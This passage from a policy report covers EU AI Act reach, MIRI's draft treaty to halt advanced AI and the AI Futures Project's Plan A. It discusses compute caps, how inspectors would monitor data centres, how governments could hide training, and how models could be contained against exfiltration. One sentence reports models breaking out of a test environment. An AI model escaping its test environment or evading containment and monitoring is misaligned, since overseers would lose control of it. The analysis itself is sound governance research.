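Japan's 2025 AI law, by contrast, promotes the technology and contains no fines for companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the EU itself was shifting from regulation towards innovation, with consequences for its influence on norms abroad. Legislators in South Korea or California have less reason to copy a rule that the EU has postponed. They are more likely to copy the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU kept and began to enforce on time, especially if the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic lead to visible improvements.

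### Models that are never sold in Europe

The AI Act gives the EU almost no direct control over a model that its developer keeps out of Europe, such as a research model inside an American laboratory or a Chinese model for the domestic market.

European rules can still indirectly affect models that a company never sells. If OpenAI builds a more secure test environment because the Commission asks how its models broke out of the old one, it will probably use the new one for its unsold models too. A company also has one security team and one set of habits for handling incidents, which are likely to carry over to all its models. But European law doesn't require companies to extend these protections to models they don't sell, so a developer under pressure could exempt a secret project from them.

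The Act can also ease the competitive pressure on American companies. Each may hesitate to spend time on testing if its rivals don't, and Congress has not imposed a common rule. The EU can impose one on any company that wants European customers. It has much less influence on Chinese developers, which have few customers in Europe. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights could also try to exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did.

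The EU could gain influence over AI companies if other countries adopted the same safety rules. A company that refuses a costly rule gives up its profit from every market that requires it, so a rule shared by Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would be much harder to refuse than one in Europe alone. Neither the United States nor China would have to agree to this. But all of these countries except Canada belong to Pax Silica, and Helberg wants its members to agree on what he calls a "pro-innovation agenda on AI", according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026).

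Europe has leverage even over AI that never enters its market, because makers of the most advanced chips need machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The Netherlands already bars ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. To make the remaining sales depend on AI safety, the Dutch government would have to threaten to withhold machines from the factories that supply American laboratories. That would risk Europe's access to the chips that the EU joined Pax Silica to secure.

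## Proposals for a verified US–China limit on AI development

None of the European, Chinese or American plans for global rules would limit how capable an AI model may be. Two American research groups have worked out how such a limit might operate if the US and Chinese governments ever wanted one. Each government would still expect the other to cheat, so it would need to detect cheating in time to respond.

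### A halt and a managed slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, argues that nobody knows how to control AI far beyond human ability, and that building it too soon could lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI researchers, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such AI, for decades if necessary. The treaty would limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model.

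| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ | Prohibited |

The cap is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the cap allows. People could keep using existing models, but with 2025 methods nobody could legally train a new model as good as the best existing ones.

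The United States and China would form the proposed treaty's first Executive Council. It would make new decisions only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body that coordinates inspections. Within 120 days, every member would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a registered site open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Members would also ban research into better training methods for general AI, training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on self-driving cars, medical AI and other narrow uses could continue.

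Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they propose starting with confidence-building and sharing information, and adding the binding limits later. The halt has no end date, but members might lift it once researchers had a track record of several years in solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

Plan A, which the non-profit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it at today's level. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. According to the economist Li Gan's summary in *Agreements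 Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, says that before the pause the US and Chinese governments would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only in data centres that the other country can audit. During the pause, researchers would use the expert-level AI to work on alignment.

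*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for preferring this to an indefinite halt: a halt would almost certainly collapse within some years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year pause might not be long enough to solve alignment, and that leaders who had prepared for a long halt could always end it early.

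### What inspectors could observe

Inspectors would start with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to find. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. Governments would have to find groups that small through sales records, police work and whistleblowers. Plan A estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

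New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a registered site. They would also need access to China's chipmakers, whose output is growing.

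A chip's location doesn't reveal its use, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Inspectors could combine several methods:

- They measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic.
- They require slow connections between chips. Training involves far more exchange of data between chips than ordinary use, so slow cables can make it impractical while customers notice little.
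- They have the operator declare each job, then rerun some of the jobs to see whether the results match.
- If they still lack confidence, they have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stay off.

Algorithms are much harder to observe, because a better training method has no physical location and uses no power until someone tests it. The draft treaty relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential to frontier work. A secret programme that hired many of them would probably attract attention, but a few people could make an important discovery without outsiders noticing.

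Small training runs fall between these cases. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$, so one hidden group of that size poses little threat. But a government could hide a thousand such groups for about $500 million. If they worked together without losing speed, they would reach the cap in about 18 hours. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for that today, but researchers keep finding ways to train models across distant sites, so the draft bans such research.

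### How better algorithms erode the limit

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit operations as a substitute, and the substitute gets worse as methods improve. Suppose that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years, a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that once required

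$$10^{24} \times r^t \text{ operations.}$$

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 for $r$, while Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. If $r$ is 3, a legal training run after two years would be equivalent to $9 \times 10^{24}$ of the old operations, nearly three times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. If $r$ is 60, it would be equivalent to $3.6 \times 10^{27}$.

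To hold AI ability constant, the two governments would have to keep lowering the cap. It would reach $10^{22}$, the level below which the draft requires no approval, in a little over four years at the lower rate and about 13 months at the higher rate. After that, they would have to inspect smaller and smaller groups of chips, and perhaps eventually home computers.

MIRI's draft forbids this research, while Plan A requires companies to publish it so that nobody can gain a lead by keeping a discovery secret and each government can see what the other's laboratories know. However, publication also gives every new method to any hidden project, leaving a shortage of chips as the main obstacle to cheating. A ban avoids this problem but works only if researchers obey it, and interviewing people would be a much less useful check if an AI could do the research itself.

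### An agreement with a clock

A pause could become harder to keep as both countries accumulated chips, even if algorithms did not improve. Gan analyzes a three-year pause in which a leader and a follower, six months apart, agree to stop improving their models but continue safety research.

If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. A follower that resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it learns mostly from the leader's work and finds less to learn as it gets closer. This response window, the "clock", shrinks as the pause goes on because computing power in the model doubles every six months even during the pause. With more chips, a follower that resumes after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7.

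Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while the other side advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The countries choose a level of monitoring, $m$, which is the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose cheating. If the response window is $w$ months, monitoring catches cheating in time with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$, and both countries then return to a race. Monitoring at level $m$ costs each country $27 \times m$.

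The agreement has to meet two conditions. Cheating must not pay on average:

$$2.5 \ge (1 - e^{-mw}) \times 1.0 + e^{-mw} \times 3.2, \quad\text{which means}\quad m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring must also cost less than a country gains by pausing instead of racing:

$$2.5 - 27m \ge 1.0, \quad\text{which means}\quad m \le 0.0556.$$

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

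At a review one year into the agreement, the window is 8.61 months and the countries need monitoring of $m = 0.0445$. This lowers each country's payoff by 1.20, leaving 1.30. That is more than the 1.0 each would get from racing, so the pause can continue. After two years, the window is 5.74 months and the necessary monitoring lowers each payoff by 1.80, leaving only 0.70, so both countries would rather race. Racing becomes the better option at month 18.9.

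The result depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how long a government takes to restart its programme after an alarm.

| Monitoring cost | Last month in which the pause can hold, with an instant restart | With a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never starts | Never starts |

If the cost is halved, the pause holds for almost its full length. By month 31.8, only about four months remain, and the planned restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up. If the cost is doubled, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day.

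Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. In the model, joint racing remains stable even when a pause could work. Still, the example shows what negotiators could change, most importantly the growth in computing power and the cost of monitoring. If computing power doubled every three months, a pause would hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If it stopped growing, the window for a pause would stop shrinking. MIRI's draft lets the council cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would directly slow the growth in computing power. If the two countries also committed to equal safety research and could verify it, the pause would hold until month 25.5.

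Gan's model may fit the United States and China poorly because its follower is very weak on its own, with a research pace only 13 percent of the leader's at the same level of ability. Since 2022 the United States has acquired roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a sevenfold difference would give China about 38 percent of the American pace. In Gan's results, cooperation ends at month 8.0 when the follower's pace is 27 percent of the leader's, and at month 2.5 when it is 42 percent. If these rough figures apply, an agreement at the baseline cost would last less than a year.

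The cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable in the model also has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter a government that decides by average outcomes, but a president whose advisers said that a secret breakout by the other country would succeed two times in three might well refuse to sign. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

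### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment. It omits a security risk that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. They argued in 2020 that a country will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival does the same, but inspectors who see enough to be reassured may also learn how to attack or overtake the country they inspect. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

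Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had good reason to distrust the UN's weapons inspections. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used them to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Data centres raise the same difficulty, to an extent that depends on the method.

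| Method | What it can establish | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip sites | Where the declared chips are | A list of targets |
| Slow connections between chips | That the chips can't easily train a large model together | Very little |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether the operator declared them honestly | Training code and data |
| Interviews with researchers | Whether they work on banned subjects | Unpublished methods, and whom to recruit |

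The register illustrates the conflict between enforcing the treaty and protecting members that comply with it. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places partly because concentrated sites are easier to monitor and, if a member breaks the treaty, to disable. Concentration would also make a compliant member more vulnerable to attack.

Missile inspections posed a milder form of this problem. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh trucks leaving certain factories, and in some cases x-ray them, without entering the factories. They could tell whether a truck held a banned missile but learned little about how to build better missiles. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". Much of its value also lies in information that an inspector could remember or copy.

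Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest sites to verify. MIRI's draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. The draft would probably need this exception to win either government's support, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose the sites with the lightest inspection.

The best solution is probably equipment that can check one narrow fact, such as whether a group of chips has trained a large model, without revealing anything else. Slow cables already come close to this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based devices able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Plan A gives a shorter estimate of one or two years for equipment that monitors data centres. Until such equipment exists, the two governments might have to choose between intrusive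 inspection and switching the chips off.

### Why a later agreement would be harder

Barnett, also of MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The most important change would come when someone trains a model that is itself dangerous or that can largely automate AI research. Until then, inspectors can concentrate on large training sites, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But a few chips can run a trained model, so inspectors would then have to worry about every small group of chips that might hold a copy.

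Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Other changes would be more gradual. Chips would spread to more countries, sometimes through smuggling, and governments that expected a limit might build up hidden stocks. Algorithms would improve, companies would have more money to oppose a limit, and the public would depend more on their products. Barnett considers improvements in algorithms and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could reverse a refusal to allow inspections.

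The case for waiting is that monitoring equipment should improve, and that an early limit would sacrifice benefits to prevent a danger that might be years away. A limit also seems politically unrealistic before a serious accident. Barnett replies that nobody will recognise the point of no return when it arrives. For now, he recommends that governments keep records of where chips are, put location devices in new ones, encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them, and fund research on monitoring. These measures are less burdensome than a limit. They don't stop development, and either country could begin alone, so they make sense even for a government that doubts it will ever want a limit.

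Barnett's argument counts against Plan A's timetable, which would allow expert-level AI before the pause. To address this, Plan A would keep those models in guarded data centres whose outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model would take decades. Making a one-terabyte model take 20 years to copy would limit outgoing traffic to about 13 kilobits a second, enough for a chatbot to send text to perhaps ten people at once. Larger models would allow faster connections, but it is hard to see how a site that secure could serve millions of customers.

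### Cheating, force and concentrated power

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing Plan A and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The United States would have the same temptation to cheat. Plan A's defence is mostly that a secret project would have relatively little computing power. In its example, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

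This defence works better for Plan A than for a long halt. Running at half speed, 500,000 H100s would need only about 34 minutes to perform the $10^{24}$ operations that MIRI's draft allows. During a halt, a hidden project of that size could soon overtake the most advanced existing AI, whereas under Plan A it would have to catch up with audited companies that keep improving until 2035. The estimate of a decade is still shaky, as *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about hidden projects and different intuitions within the team.

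Outsiders may also fail to notice a large programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The convention provided for no routine inspections, so the case supports strict verification as much as distrust.

Detecting a violation helps only if someone responds to it. Under MIRI's draft, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways, which could include military force against a small country. Between the United States and China, an attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war, so the realistic threat is that the other country would restart its own AI programme.

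Barnett expects that leaders who fear AI enough to stop their own development would also be willing to enforce a limit on others. This is plausible for sanctions, but the same fear may make leaders less willing to restart development. In Gan's model, under the AI Futures Project's assumptions, which give a race an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a leader who discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

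The two countries would therefore need a punishment that is safer than racing. The draft treaty mentions devices that would let the council switch off chips remotely, but the council acts by consensus, so a cheating member could presumably block the order. Plan A puts each side's newest computers on territory that the other can reach. This gives both countries something to lose, but each would have to trust its rival not to use that power in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

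*Plan A by AI 2040* warns that if a deal collapsed, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never made the deal. This is likely if chips have accumulated in the meantime. But researchers would also have had extra years to work on safety. Gan assumes that one year of safety research cuts the risk at every later level of AI ability by almost two-thirds. If safety research is much less productive than that, a short pause followed by a collapse could leave everyone worse off.

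Critics also fear the power that a limit would give the two governments. They would supervise most of the world's AI computing and decide which research is legal, while other countries would have little say. China's government would gain another reason to watch scientists. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a constitutional challenge, and no court has settled the question. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban violates free speech.

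Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with far more power than any inspector would have. They would add safeguards such as narrow legal authority and supervision by several countries. The comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but anyone who expects it in several decades, or not at all, would be accepting extensive surveillance to guard against a remote danger.

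The same disagreement affects how much benefit each plan would give up. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, though it leaves existing models and specialised research alone. Plan A gives up much less. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Those gains come from letting AI reach the level of top human experts before the pause. Plan A would therefore lose the main advantage of MIRI's halt, which is that inspectors would never have to contain a model that can do AI research by itself.
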